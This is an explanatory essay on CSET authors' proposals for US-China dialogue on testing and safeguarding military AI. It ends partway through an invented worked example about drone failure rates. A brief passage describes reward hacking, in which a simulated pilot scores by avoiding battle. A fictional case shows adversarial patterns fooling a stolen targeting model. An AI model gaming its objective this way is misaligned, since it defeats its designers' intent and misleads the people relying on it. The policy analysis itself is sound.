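# CSET writers on US-China cooperation over the safety and testing of military AI

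## How a failure of military AI could start or worsen a crisis

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance imagery, propose targets, steer drones and advise commanders. The United States, China and Russia treat it as a source of national strength and develop much of their military AI in secret. A failure in one country's system can still endanger other countries. A missile fired by mistake may land on a neighbour's territory, and leaders there then have to decide whether the strike was deliberate.

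The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research centre at Georgetown University whose papers give their authors' views. *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a December 2019 CSET paper by Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania, considered whether rivals that distrust each other still share an interest in each other's AI not failing. Imbrie and Kania worried most that a military that fears falling behind may rush to field systems that are unsafe or barely tested. They cited Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone with autonomous navigation that Russia reportedly planned to deploy by 2027. They thought the shared interest was real enough to propose several measures, but warned that cooperation to make machine learning more reliable may help a competitor field AI-enabled weapons sooner.

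Diplomats call many proposals of this sort confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, such as notifying a rival of an exercise or publishing a policy, that make a state's conduct easier to read without limiting its weapons. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), looks to Cold War precedents, including the Incidents at Sea Agreement that Washington and Moscow reached in 1972. Talks about such steps take place among officials (Track 1), between officials and outside experts (Track 1.5), and among non-officials only (Track 2).

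### Why machine-learning systems are hard to test

Testing and evaluation (T&E) means checking whether a system does what it should under realistic conditions, before and after a military fields it. Some writers add verification and validation and call it TEVV. With ordinary software, programmers write the rules and testers check the program against them. Machine learning developers instead train a model on a large number of examples, with corrections for wrong outputs. The resulting procedure may be spread over hundreds of millions of numerical settings, most of them without a plain meaning. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats older, hand-written AI as "just software" and accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many learned components.

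Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner (2021) describe three kinds of failure in *AI Accidents*, a CSET brief. In a robustness failure, a system stops working when conditions change or an adversary interferes. In a specification failure, the system follows its designers' instruction but doesn't achieve their purpose, because the instruction captures only part of what they wanted. In an assurance failure, people can't monitor or control the system while it runs.

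The obvious worry in war is robustness, or whether a model still works in conditions unlike those it was trained in. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests, which may misidentify vehicles in a desert. The operator may get no warning of the error, because a model moved to a new environment can be both wrong and confident, as the advocacy group ARI notes in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). More data from the new environment would help, but hardly any exists for some military tasks. CNAS gives the example of early warning of a nuclear attack.

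An enemy can also cause the failure on purpose. Researchers have made advanced vision systems miss stop signs with a few small stickers, and Arnold and Toner base a fictional military scenario on that finding. Insurgents steal the code of Elendil, a US Air Force system that picks out enemy vehicles in drone footage. They use it to design patterns that the software will reliably mislabel, then paint "enemy" patterns on the roofs of school buses and "non-enemy" ones on their own vehicles. Rushed Air Force analysts order strikes that kill 140 children.

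Test results also go out of date quickly. Developers often retrain and reconfigure these systems, and each change makes the last test a less reliable guide to the current system. Training is also partly random. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells testers to allow for the chance that the same data will produce different models on different runs, and that compressing a model for other hardware will change its performance.

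Testers cannot try every input, so they take samples. Arnold and Toner point out that a sample may show that a system behaves acceptably on average but give no confidence about extreme cases. By a standard statistical rule, if a system passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in a thousand uses, but only under conditions like those of the trials.

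The Pentagon's manual withholds some of the data from developers to make the sampling more informative. Developers train a model on one set of examples, tune it on another and share a third with the testers. The testers also hold an independent set that developers never see. This set shares no examples with the others, allows for erroneous inputs and includes situations unlike those in the training data. Testers must then evaluate the model inside the complete system, together with its human operators, and keep evaluating it after it is fielded. When the Pentagon issued the manual in December 2024, it left out generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a goal) until test procedures for them had matured.

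All of this takes time, and rivalry pushes countries to hurry. CNAS describes a possible "race to the bottom" in which each country cuts its testing short for fear that another will field its systems first. Arnold and Toner find a civilian parallel in the Boeing 737 MAX, which did not use machine learning. Boeing developed it under heavy pressure to match an Airbus aircraft, and two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people. Arnold and Toner add that China faces the same accident risks as other AI powers. Perhaps the simplest argument for a shared interest is that each country feels pressure from the other, so a country that believes its rival tests properly has one less reason to skip its own tests.

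### Three pathways from failure to escalation

Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim's 2023 CSET brief, *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, examines how failures in AI that helps leaders decide better and faster than an enemy could affect a crisis. It uses three established terms for types of escalation. The RAND Corporation's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Escalation is accidental when it results from an event no leader intended, inadvertent when a side acts on purpose but misjudges how the enemy will take the act, and deliberate when a side chooses to escalate.

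An offensive operation that uses AI, or that interferes with a rival's AI, could cause accidental escalation by setting off unforeseen failures that spread to connected systems. Arnold and Toner give a fictional example, though theirs involves a defensive system. Global Eye, a US missile-defence system, can fire interceptors without human approval because a delay of seconds could make an interception fail. Unusual atmospheric conditions over the Bering Strait produce a glare, which the software mistakes for a series of missile launches, and the system fires its interceptors. Chinese radar detects them, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

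CNAS's *Time to Act* (2023) recounts an unintended launch in March 2022, when an Indian BrahMos missile came down near Mian Channu in Pakistan. It hurt nobody, and India called it an accident, but people feared that Pakistan would respond in kind. Machine learning played no known part in the misfire. A failure of military AI could still put leaders in the same position as Pakistan's, who had to judge from outside whether the launch was deliberate.

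Inadvertent escalation begins when leaders act on bad information, which an AI system can give them if it is insecure or poorly trained, or if its users apply it to a problem it does not suit. The best-known historical parallel is the false alarm of 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported the launch of five US intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. Had leaders in Moscow believed it and fired, they would have deliberately retaliated for an attack that had not happened. It is easier to imagine a less dramatic case, in which a faulty estimate of an enemy's plans leads a government to move forces as a precaution, and the enemy mistakes the movement for preparation to attack.

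Systems that feed leaders such estimates are already in use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The usual defence of this gap, that a person still decides, is only partly reassuring. People who work with a system that is nearly always right tend to stop checking it, a habit known as automation bias, although Petrov did doubt his system.

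An AI system that leaders depend on could lead them to escalate deliberately if it is compromised, even if it never gives a wrong answer. If they discover the compromise when war already looks imminent, they no longer know which of their capabilities will work or survive, and acting at once may look safer than waiting. If the Air Force had learned of the theft of Elendil's code during a standoff with a nuclear power, it could not have been sure what else the thieves had taken or how long its other targeting tools would remain usable. *Dangerous Thresholds* describes a similar "use-or-lose" pressure on new nuclear states whose few weapons might not survive a first strike. James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) shows how non-nuclear attacks on command and warning systems, such as satellites, that serve both nuclear and conventional forces could create pressure towards nuclear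 use.

History gives some grounds for doubting that such events would end in war. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) finds few conflicts that began without a policymaker's authorisation, and many occasions when leaders held back. The United States did not retaliate after Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Pakistan did not strike back after the BrahMos misfire. This history is good evidence against the idea that a malfunction leads straight to war, but weaker evidence about a future with AI. Leaders in these cases had time to think and enough sound information to justify waiting. The failures that Hoffman and Kim describe would make that information less reliable, and faster weapons would leave less time.

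Michael Horowitz (2026) suggests that knowledge of AI's risks might make leaders more careful about where they let algorithms replace people, for instance in early warning. If so, greater use of AI need not raise the danger of nuclear escalation. The argument depends on leaders knowing how their systems fail, and it is far from clear that they do.

### The dilemma, and remedies inside one military

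Hoffman and Kim find the same dilemma in all three pathways. Leaders want AI to reduce uncertainty about the battlefield, an adversary's intentions and their own ability to withstand an attack, but relying on it creates new uncertainty about how likely the system is to fail and what will follow if it does. A commander who receives a precise estimate from an AI system has to assess the system's reliability as well as the enemy. Technical fixes do not fully resolve this dilemma, since techniques that make a model more robust tend to reduce its performance or to ease one weakness while worsening another.

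They want the United States to take precautions first, and also to encourage similar ones in China. They ask militaries to set requirements for each mission. For example, a system that supports decisions might have to report a confidence level for each answer and include safeguards that detect tampering or unexpected behaviour. Unlike a general demand for "reliable AI", these requirements give testers something definite to check.

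They would also limit AI to narrow questions that suit it, such as counting vehicles in an image, where people can establish the right answer and score the model against it. They think people should still be the ones to interpret an adversary's intent, and that militaries should consider ruling AI out of some areas altogether. This proposal depends less on testing than their others do, because it limits the damage from failures that testers miss. But competition could weaken these limits. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, once asked how the United States would respond if its competitors let machines decide faster, "even if they're bad".

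Finally, they want senior decision-makers to take part in developing and testing the systems they will rely on. A minister or general who has watched a model fail in an exercise is better able to recognise a failure in a crisis. This would take a lot of time from busy people, and one demonstration will not be enough because the systems are updated rapidly.

### Where better testing helps

Testing can help most with accidental escalation. Testers can expose a missile-warning model to strange weather, corrupted sensor data and hostile inputs, and can check how the rest of the system responds when the model is wrong. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial testing and runtime assurance among its methods. In runtime assurance, a separate monitor checks the system during operation and can switch to a simpler, trusted backup. Imbrie and Kania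 warned that AI systems might interact unpredictably once deployed. No military can test alone how its systems would interact with a rival's, and American testers have no Chinese system to run against their own.

Testing helps less with inadvertent escalation. Tests can show that a model raises false alarms or overstates its confidence, but they are a poor guide to how well it judges a foreign leader's intentions, because there are few known right answers. They also cannot establish which acts the other side will treat as crossing a line. For that problem, *Dangerous Thresholds* recommends studying the adversary's thresholds and stating one's own openly.

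Testing can lower or raise the risk of deliberate escalation, depending on when it happens. Thorough checks before a system is fielded make a hidden compromise less likely. But if a check uncovers tampering during a crisis, the discovery could push leaders to act first. A backup they trust helps in that case, because they can lose one system without expecting to lose the war.

Some of the danger would remain even if every system passed its tests. CNAS warns that AI that works properly could speed up combat until people can't keep up, a prospect that both American and Chinese writers have discussed. If two accurate systems responded to each other within seconds, leaders could lack the time that Kennedy's advisers had during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

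## What CSET authors propose, from shared definitions to shared safeguards

A military's own tests can't show how a rival's systems or commanders will react, so it has to engage with the rival to find out. Imbrie and Kania proposed a sequence of steps for this in a January 2020 article for CSET, published a month after their longer paper. Governments would begin by agreeing on definitions and would share technology only if the earlier steps had gone well. The early steps give away little, so governments that distrust each other can take them. The later steps might do more to prevent an accident, but a dishonest partner could also gain more from them.

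### Common definitions and open research

Imbrie and Kania would start with common definitions of the core concepts, so that two governments making the same promise mean the same thing by it. For example, one government might take "human control" to mean that a person approves every strike, and another that a person can call a strike off. If they jointly promised human control, they would not discover the difference until a crisis.

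"Safety" is harder to define. Chinese work on AI safety covers reliability and "controllability", much like American work, but Imbrie and Kania note that it also seems to cover AI's effect on social stability. A chatbot that accurately answers questions about a banned protest might count as unsafe by a Chinese definition, even though it would be working properly by an American one. Negotiators can partly avoid the problem by choosing narrower terms. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) suggest a common definition of an "AI incident", along with rules on what to report and to whom. China already has experience with incident reporting, since all three of its AI regulations at the time required some, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). But a military has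 a strong reason to keep quiet about a failure that an enemy could exploit.

The next step is for governments to exchange the policies and reasoning that guide how they design and field military AI, in the hope of correcting a rival's mistaken fears. In a panel discussion published as CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research gave the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons as an example. The United States drew a lot of criticism for publishing it, but Vignard thought it gave other countries something to build on. A published policy can't reassure anyone about matters it leaves out, and a suspicious rival may not believe the rest. Imbrie and Kania themselves say that militaries tend to judge each other by the worst case.

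Imbrie and Kania also want joint projects to review published research and share good practice. They suggest working together on selected topics, such as standards for verifying and validating autonomous vehicles. This is a sensible choice, because autonomous vehicles and military targeting models have much the same trouble with unfamiliar surroundings, and the two countries could work on it without discussing weapons. According to Gupta's *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)* (2020), the 2019 paper also recommends translating each other's work, and points to Apollo-Soyuz, the joint American and Soviet space mission, as a sign that science can help diplomacy.

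Researchers already do some of this on their own. American and Chinese AI researchers co-author more papers than researchers from any other two countries, and China has been the United States' largest foreign partner in AI safety research since 2017, as Bucknall and colleagues report. Most American AI safety papers, however, have no foreign co-author. The main weakness of joint review is that published research may have little to do with what a military builds in secret.

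Gupta also reports a more demanding idea, reviving "Open Skies" for AI. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that President Eisenhower proposed in July 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, and that Moscow rejected the plan two weeks later. A later Open Skies Treaty allowed such flights. Its members accepted them partly because they could control what the visitors saw. The aircraft carried only certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the host country could inspect them before take-off.

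The equivalent for software isn't obvious, because a photograph can show how many bombers stand on a runway but not whether a model is robust. Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, told the CNAS panel about research into how a computer could check a property of a system without revealing the system to the people running the check. Toner compared this to a sniffer dog, which lets border agents inspect a suitcase without opening it. As of 2021, though, there was no good way to verify what AI a military was using, and Toner expected the work to take years.

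### Talks among experts

Imbrie and Kania propose using Track 2 and Track 1.5 talks to work on concrete technical problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. A simulated pilot that earns points for surviving, for example, might learn to avoid the battle. Others are robustness when the context changes, procedures for verification and validation, and scalable oversight, which means supervising a system whose work is too extensive or difficult for people to check piece by piece.

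These problems suit unofficial talks because they arise in civilian AI too. An American and a Chinese engineer can compare ways of detecting reward hacking without either describing a weapon. The participants also get to know one another, which may matter more in the long run than any particular finding. RAND argues that earlier contact between American and Soviet specialists helped the two countries cooperate on nuclear safety, and that the lack of such contact hindered US cooperation with China and Pakistan.

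Unofficial talks can continue when official ones stop. In July 2026, American and Chinese experts met near Beijing to discuss nuclear security, as part of a dialogue that began in 2018. By the time they met, strategic competition had derailed official engagement on the subject, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which co-hosted the meeting. The case also shows how little such talks can do alone, since years of meetings did not prevent official engagement from breaking down, though they kept the experts in touch.

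### Common test methods

The next step is shared methods of T&E, including for safety-critical systems, where a failure can kill people. Imbrie and Kania want governments to take part because companies won't necessarily pay for test methods that benefit everyone. The two sides would exchange their procedures for choosing test cases, varying the conditions and reporting the results. Each would then have some basis for judging the other's claim to have tested a system properly. Gupta's example is judging how well a system distinguishes military targets from civilian ones.

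Two countries can agree on how to test a model and still disagree on what counts as passing. Suppose they test the same missile-warning model on 1,000 sensor recordings, of which 100 show real launches. On a sensitive setting, the model catches 99 launches and raises 45 false alarms. On a stricter setting, it catches 90 and raises 2 false alarms. The strict setting is more accurate overall (98.8 per cent against 95.4), but it misses ten launches instead of one. A country whose few missiles might not survive a first strike could reasonably prefer the sensitive setting, though its neighbours would have to live with the false alarms. Gupta's summary includes a proposal that governments discuss how they weigh these two kinds of error. That discussion could be more useful than agreeing on the test itself, but it is also more delicate, because an attacker would like to know how strong a signal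 must be to trigger the alarm.

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can work together more easily on protocols than on evaluations, since protocols mostly record what all the parties already know. On this view, two militaries could agree that each will keep a set of test data hidden from its own developers, as the Pentagon requires, without showing each other the data. Bucknall and colleagues add that countries and companies often use standard-setting to advance their own interests.

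### From experts to officers

Imbrie and Kania think discussion of testing could eventually move into talks between the armed forces. They would also add AI to existing American dialogues with China and Russia on cyber security, nuclear issues and strategic stability. Officials in those dialogues would exchange views on how greater autonomy could lead to an unintended engagement. Imbrie and Kania hope the officials would at least come to a shared understanding of the danger.

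Officers can discuss things that outside experts can't, such as how a patrol would respond if the other side's drone crossed a line. That makes these talks the most direct remedy for inadvertent escalation. They are also the easiest to disrupt, because a government can cancel a military meeting to protest something unrelated.

Toner also favoured direct military talks. The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, had just recommended them. The commission wanted to add AI to the existing strategic security dialogue with Russia and set up a similar dialogue with China. So Imbrie and Kania's plan was probably easier to carry out with Russia than with China, where the US would first have had to create much of the forum.

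### Sharing safeguards, and the precedent of the nuclear lock

If all this worked, governments could look for safety research they were willing to share. Imbrie and Kania mention failsafe mechanisms, which put a system into a safe state when something goes wrong, and supervisory algorithms, which watch another program as it runs. They accept that the exchange could be one-sided or that a partner could exploit it, so they suggest first discussing what each side would share to see whether the idea is workable.

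Their precedent is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States first wanted these locks because of its allies. Documents at the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, show American concern that an ally might seize a weapon or that a mentally ill person might try to fire one. President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO countries in Europe until plans existed to fit the locks. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he ordered the locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether held by American or allied forces.

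Accounts differ on what the Soviet Union received. Imbrie and Kania write that the United States "offered to share" the locks. Toner said in 2021 that the Americans "just handed" the technology to the Soviets. Bucknall and colleagues, who are the most specific, say that the United States shared basic designs in the early 1960s. None of the three accounts traces what Soviet engineers did with the information. The case is therefore good evidence that a government will sometimes help a rival control its weapons, but much weaker evidence that the help prevented an accident.

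After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration debated whether to give Pakistan the locks and decided against it, although Washington had earlier helped France and Russia with nuclear security, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007). RAND explains that one American fear was that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness. Trust alone can't explain why the United States helped its main enemy but refused a partner in its war on terrorism. In the Soviet case, both sides gained from the help, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons.

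Many AI safety techniques lack that last advantage. A lock adds a condition that someone must meet before a weapon will fire, but it doesn't improve the weapon's aim. By contrast, a training method that makes a targeting model safer by helping it cope with fog also helps it hit more targets. RAND gives other examples of techniques with two uses. Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers to make it respect freedom and equality, or to make it follow Communist Party ideology. They can also turn a test of a model's hacking skill into training material for hacking.

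Failsafes are closer to locks, which may be why Imbrie and Kania chose them. Their article opens with a drone like Russia's Poseidon that has lost its way and entered another country's waters. A failsafe could disarm the drone whenever it could no longer establish its position. American engineers could explain that principle to Russian ones without improving the drone's navigation or knowing exactly what triggers the failsafe. Russia would have good reason to hide the triggers, since an enemy could use them to switch the drone off. Cryptography already works this way, with countries agreeing on common standards through international bodies and each keeping its own secure implementation.

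The comparison fits supervisory algorithms less well. A program that detects a targeting model's errors needs a good standard of correct performance, and engineers could use that standard to improve the model. They may also have to design the program for one particular system, which would make it hard to share without describing that system.

### The conditions

Imbrie and Kania attach several conditions to their programme, including that exchanges be as reciprocal and symmetrical as possible. This is difficult when one side is more open than the other. The Pentagon publishes its test manuals, for instance, so the American side has already disclosed a good deal before any discussion of testing begins. A practical remedy would be for each side to describe one past failure and what it changed afterwards.

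They also ask participants to guard against espionage and technology transfer, and Americans in particular to protect their personal cyber security. Universities and companies already have rules for foreign partnerships, such as checking a partner against sanctions lists. Bucknall and colleagues object that few of these rules address the particular technology involved. An official could clear every participant and still miss that the technique under discussion has a military use. In joint development, a partner could also plant a hidden weakness in the shared code. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such code in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

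Openness about human rights is the condition most likely to hinder talks, because Chinese officials may refuse to attend if it is required. Imbrie and Kania insist that talks with China on AI ethics, safety and security address censorship and surveillance, including the use of facial recognition against Uighurs in Xinjiang, where they say the government is committing crimes against humanity. The condition has a practical basis as well as a moral one, since a method that makes image recognition more robust could be used in police cameras as well as drones. As a partial solution, Gupta suggests that if officials avoid a subject in Track 1 to protect other goals, experts should still raise it elsewhere.

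Finally, Imbrie and Kania want regular reviews of what the dialogues achieve, and better coordination in Washington. In 2020 they could find no single office in the State Department, the Defense Department or elsewhere in the US government that tracked the dialogues, so a group of experts could make progress without any official hearing of it. They propose meetings between officials and non-officials throughout the process. That might make the unofficial experts more guarded, since part of their value is that they don't speak for a government. Still, better coordination is the easiest condition to meet, because it needs nobody's agreement outside Washington.

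### Steps that need no agreement

Later CSET advice depends less on China's willingness to cooperate. In a 2023 CSET brief, Hoffman and Kim recommend that the United States explain the practices and safeguards that limit the risks of its decision-support systems, partly as an example to China. They also recommend developing technical safeguards and good practice with other countries. This proposal resembles the last of Imbrie and Kania's measures and faces the same difficulties.

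Their third recommendation, which goes further than anything in the 2020 article, is that the United States commit to restraint in offensive operations that use AI or target other countries' AI, where there is a serious risk of escalation. Better testing might not prevent the crises they have in mind. If American hackers broke into a Chinese warning system, the intrusion could cause accidental escalation, or deliberate escalation if Chinese leaders discovered it. Not breaking in avoids both dangers. But China would struggle to confirm that the United States was keeping its word, because these operations are secret and an intruder who is only spying can look much like one preparing an attack. Keeping the promise would still protect against American mistakes, even if it did little to calm Chinese fears.

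Toner made a similar case in 2021 for public statements that a country can make without waiting for others to reciprocate. The national commission had recommended that Washington affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, then ask Russia and China to do the same. Toner called this an easy decision and compared it to President Nixon's choice to give up offensive biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Michael Horowitz, another member of the CNAS panel, added that the Biological Weapons Convention has helped create a strong norm even though it has no verification system. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

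Toner also wanted the United States to tell Russia and China plainly that machine-learning systems weren't ready for the battlefield. Toner called this an "open secret" among specialists and couldn't see why leaders didn't say it more loudly. Horowitz replied that the Pentagon understood the problem better than people thought, and that its caution about what it deployed was the best evidence. But Paul Scharre, who chaired the discussion, said the senior leaders he heard mostly talked about going faster and left testing for later.

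Toner's argument is stronger if Horowitz was right about American caution, because talking only about speed then gives rivals a false reason to hurry. Militaries now use machine learning in operations, so any government making Toner's 2021 statement today would have to qualify it, but it could still name the uses it doesn't yet know how to test.

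## What Chinese experts say about testing, and whether sharing would help China's weapons

Whether it is wise to share safety methods with China depends partly on how reliable a weapon must be before China's military will field it. If the military waits for good test results, outside help may let it field the weapon sooner. If it works to a fixed date, it will field the weapon anyway, so help can only make the weapon safer. Imbrie and Kania said in 2019 that someone should study how much different countries care about reliability, but they did not do so themselves.

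### What Chinese defence experts write

CSET's Sam Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, partly filled this gap by reading what Chinese specialists write for each other. Bresnick searched an academic database for articles from 2020 to 2022 that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability", and read the 130 that concerned military AI. Of these, 59 discussed barriers to developing or fielding the technology. Members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, or of its academies wrote 20. Engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. The other 11 had authors who gave no affiliation or worked elsewhere.

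These authors expect a lot from AI, including a chance for China to overtake the United States, but many distrust current systems. They complain that people can't follow how a model reaches its answers, which they consider dangerous in nuclear early warning. They know that doctored inputs can fool neural networks, and some think unreliable AI weapons could make war between great powers more likely. In a Lawfare article that CSET summarises, Bresnick adds that many of them fear rapid, uncontrollable escalation. The search terms probably account for some of this pessimism, since an article about AI and strategic stability is likely to focus on dangers.

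Chinese experts' complaints about test and evaluation (T&E) resemble those of American testers. They say that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation that might arise in a future war, and that trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous. Testers also struggle to measure how "intelligent" a system is, and they lack standards. Some experts want standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles, or dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment. Others want manufacturers, network suppliers and users to test their own parts thoroughly before anyone connects them. Testers would then check a drone by itself and again as a member of a swarm.

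China also lacks realistic data. It has not fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises are smaller and less intense than combat. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy report that the military still records some data on paper and seldom digitises it. Even a real battle might not help much, because confusion and enemy deception make the data hard to label correctly.

Bresnick cautions that authors outside the PLA may not know about its latest systems, that those inside may not be free to discuss them, and that censorship, including self-censorship, could distort the sample. Bresnick also does not claim that these authors influence the PLA. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treats a recommendation as a sign that something is lacking. That is reasonable, but authors may also recommend projects that would benefit them, such as a new test centre they hope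 to run.

Bresnick recommends that the two governments discuss standards for testing military AI, along with limits on AI in nuclear command and other confidence-building measures. Binding agreements seemed out of reach because the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, had just exposed tensions between the two sides. The articles suggest that Chinese specialists would have plenty to contribute to such a discussion, though it is less clear that their superiors would let them.

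### What the PLA buys and tests

Later CSET studies examine what the PLA does. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Some paid for testing. One drone maker won a contract to develop ways to verify the performance of a sensing system on the Rainbow-4 drone, and Northwestern Polytechnical University received almost $700,000 to design and verify an algorithm. These descriptions come from the titles of public notices, which cover a small fraction of Chinese military procurement. The titles don't show how strict the checks were or what the PLA does with a system that fails.

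In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 requests that the PLA sent to potential suppliers in the same two years. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out prototypes. Such deadlines leave little time for thorough testing, though that matters less for a prototype than for a weapon in service. The requests don't show which systems the PLA later adopted.

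Some requests do set demanding targets, such as one for cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. To be 95 per cent confident that a camera met this target, a tester would need 30 million trials without a failure, by the same rule under which 3,000 such trials support a claim of one failure in a thousand. Testers can run that many stored images through recognition software, but they can't fire that many missiles. One can therefore infer little about the PLA's weapons from evidence that it measures its cameras carefully.

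The requests also include many systems to support commanders' decisions. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA hopes these will make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. This is worrying, because an officer who needs the software's help to make decisions is poorly equipped to notice when it is wrong. Probasco and colleagues want the United States to prepare to counter these systems and to discuss their responsible use with China. Like Bresnick, they doubt that the two governments will make binding commitments, but they think talks could help establish minimum technical standards.

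The PLA also compares systems in competitions, which Julie George described in an April 2026 article for CSET. In the 2023 "Game of Huashan", drone swarms had to strike, intercept and encircle targets under conditions meant to resemble combat. An air force contest between air-combat algorithms drew 306 teams. Another event tested cheap drones in live flight, and the winners may be added to procurement lists.

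These contests are a form of testing, but they mainly reward performance. An algorithm that wins nine duels and attacks a friendly aircraft in the tenth might still take the prize. When the organisers of one contest listed the faults of China's defences against drone swarms, they named low autonomy, slow responses and trouble handling several targets at once, which are problems of capability rather than safety.

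Chinese specialists clearly care about reliability, and the PLA funds some testing. But none of these studies identifies a failure rate that would stop the PLA from fielding a weapon, so they only partly answer the question that Imbrie and Kania left open.

### Whether help would speed up China's weapons

The main objection to sharing, which Imbrie and Kania raise themselves, is that it may speed up a rival's weapons development. Bresnick's findings support the proposals, because engineers who worry about testing are natural partners for talks. But they also support the objection. The PLA hopes to win wars by linking sensors, networks and weapons into one large system, and Bresnick lists weak standards and weak testing and evaluation among the most serious obstacles to that plan. Soldiers may also refuse to use a system they don't trust. If American advice solved these problems, it would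 make China's forces stronger as well as safer.

RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. A military is more likely to give important work to AI that seems trustworthy. A slightly safer but still unreliable model could therefore be deployed and cause a crisis, whereas a plainly bad model would stay in the laboratory. Safety research can also have unexpected uses. Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, has in a few cases led to more efficient designs. Such designs would be valuable to Chinese developers who can't buy enough advanced chips because of US export controls.

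One reply is that China's researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true, but says that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. The reply also weakens the case for sharing, because if China is about to discover a method itself, getting it from the United States will prevent few accidents.

Washington also cannot easily confine its help to Chinese civilians. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that won at least two of the PLA's contracts. Almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and the great majority of these were not under US sanctions. Some civilian universities win contracts too. An American laboratory that checked a partner against a sanctions list would therefore miss most of the PLA's newer suppliers. Wider sanctions would catch more of them but also end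 some harmless research. Bresnick told the *Wall Street Journal*, in remarks CSET reproduces, that this "sledgehammer approach" has momentum "because it's easy". It seems safer to choose what to share on the assumption that the PLA will see it.

### What each kind of sharing gives away

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They favour work on protocols and on ways to verify claims about AI, and they consider evaluations and shared infrastructure, such as computing centres, among the harder areas. Their ranking rests on reasoned judgement rather than measurements, mostly concerns civilian AI, and does not assess the benefits of cooperation. RAND likewise prefers less technical subjects, such as risk management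 and incident reporting. Neither ranks what two militaries might tell each other about testing, but their reasoning suggests how to do so.

Definitions give away the least. Knowing what the Pentagon counts as a failure doesn't help a missile find its target.

Testing procedures cover matters such as who approves a system, when an update requires a new test and which data developers may not see. The Pentagon already publishes much of this. Still, the procedures have some military value to China, whose own experts say it lacks standards, because they would help Chinese suppliers build parts that work together.

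Test methods reveal more, because a technique for finding the inputs that fool a model helps engineers repair their own model and may also help them attack someone else's. Bucknall and colleagues give an example from language models. Testers trying to bring out a model's best performance found that telling it to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in jointly evaluating the systems that monitor and control a model, which makes those systems a better subject for talks than the model itself.

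Sharing test data would usually give away even more. Engineers can train a model on labelled radar recordings as soon as they receive them, and the recordings also show what American sensors can detect. Such data would be especially valuable to China because it is short of combat data. Early experiments suggest that testers may be able to run evaluations in a secure environment without revealing the data.

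Sharing robustness techniques would help China's weapons the most, because these techniques improve the weapon directly. But the order can vary. A set of ordinary road images would help the PLA less than a good method for detecting decoys.

### A worked example

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose China plans to field 100 armed patrol drones, and each year one drone in 100 has a failure serious enough to start a crisis. An American technique would cut that rate to one in 200. The comparison covers ten years and measures service in drone-years, so 100 drones serving for six years make 600 drone-years.

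In the first case, the PLA will field the drones after four years regardless of the test results. Without help, six failures are expected over 600 drone-years at the higher failure rate. Help would cut that to three without giving China any extra service from the drones, so the United States gains by sharing.

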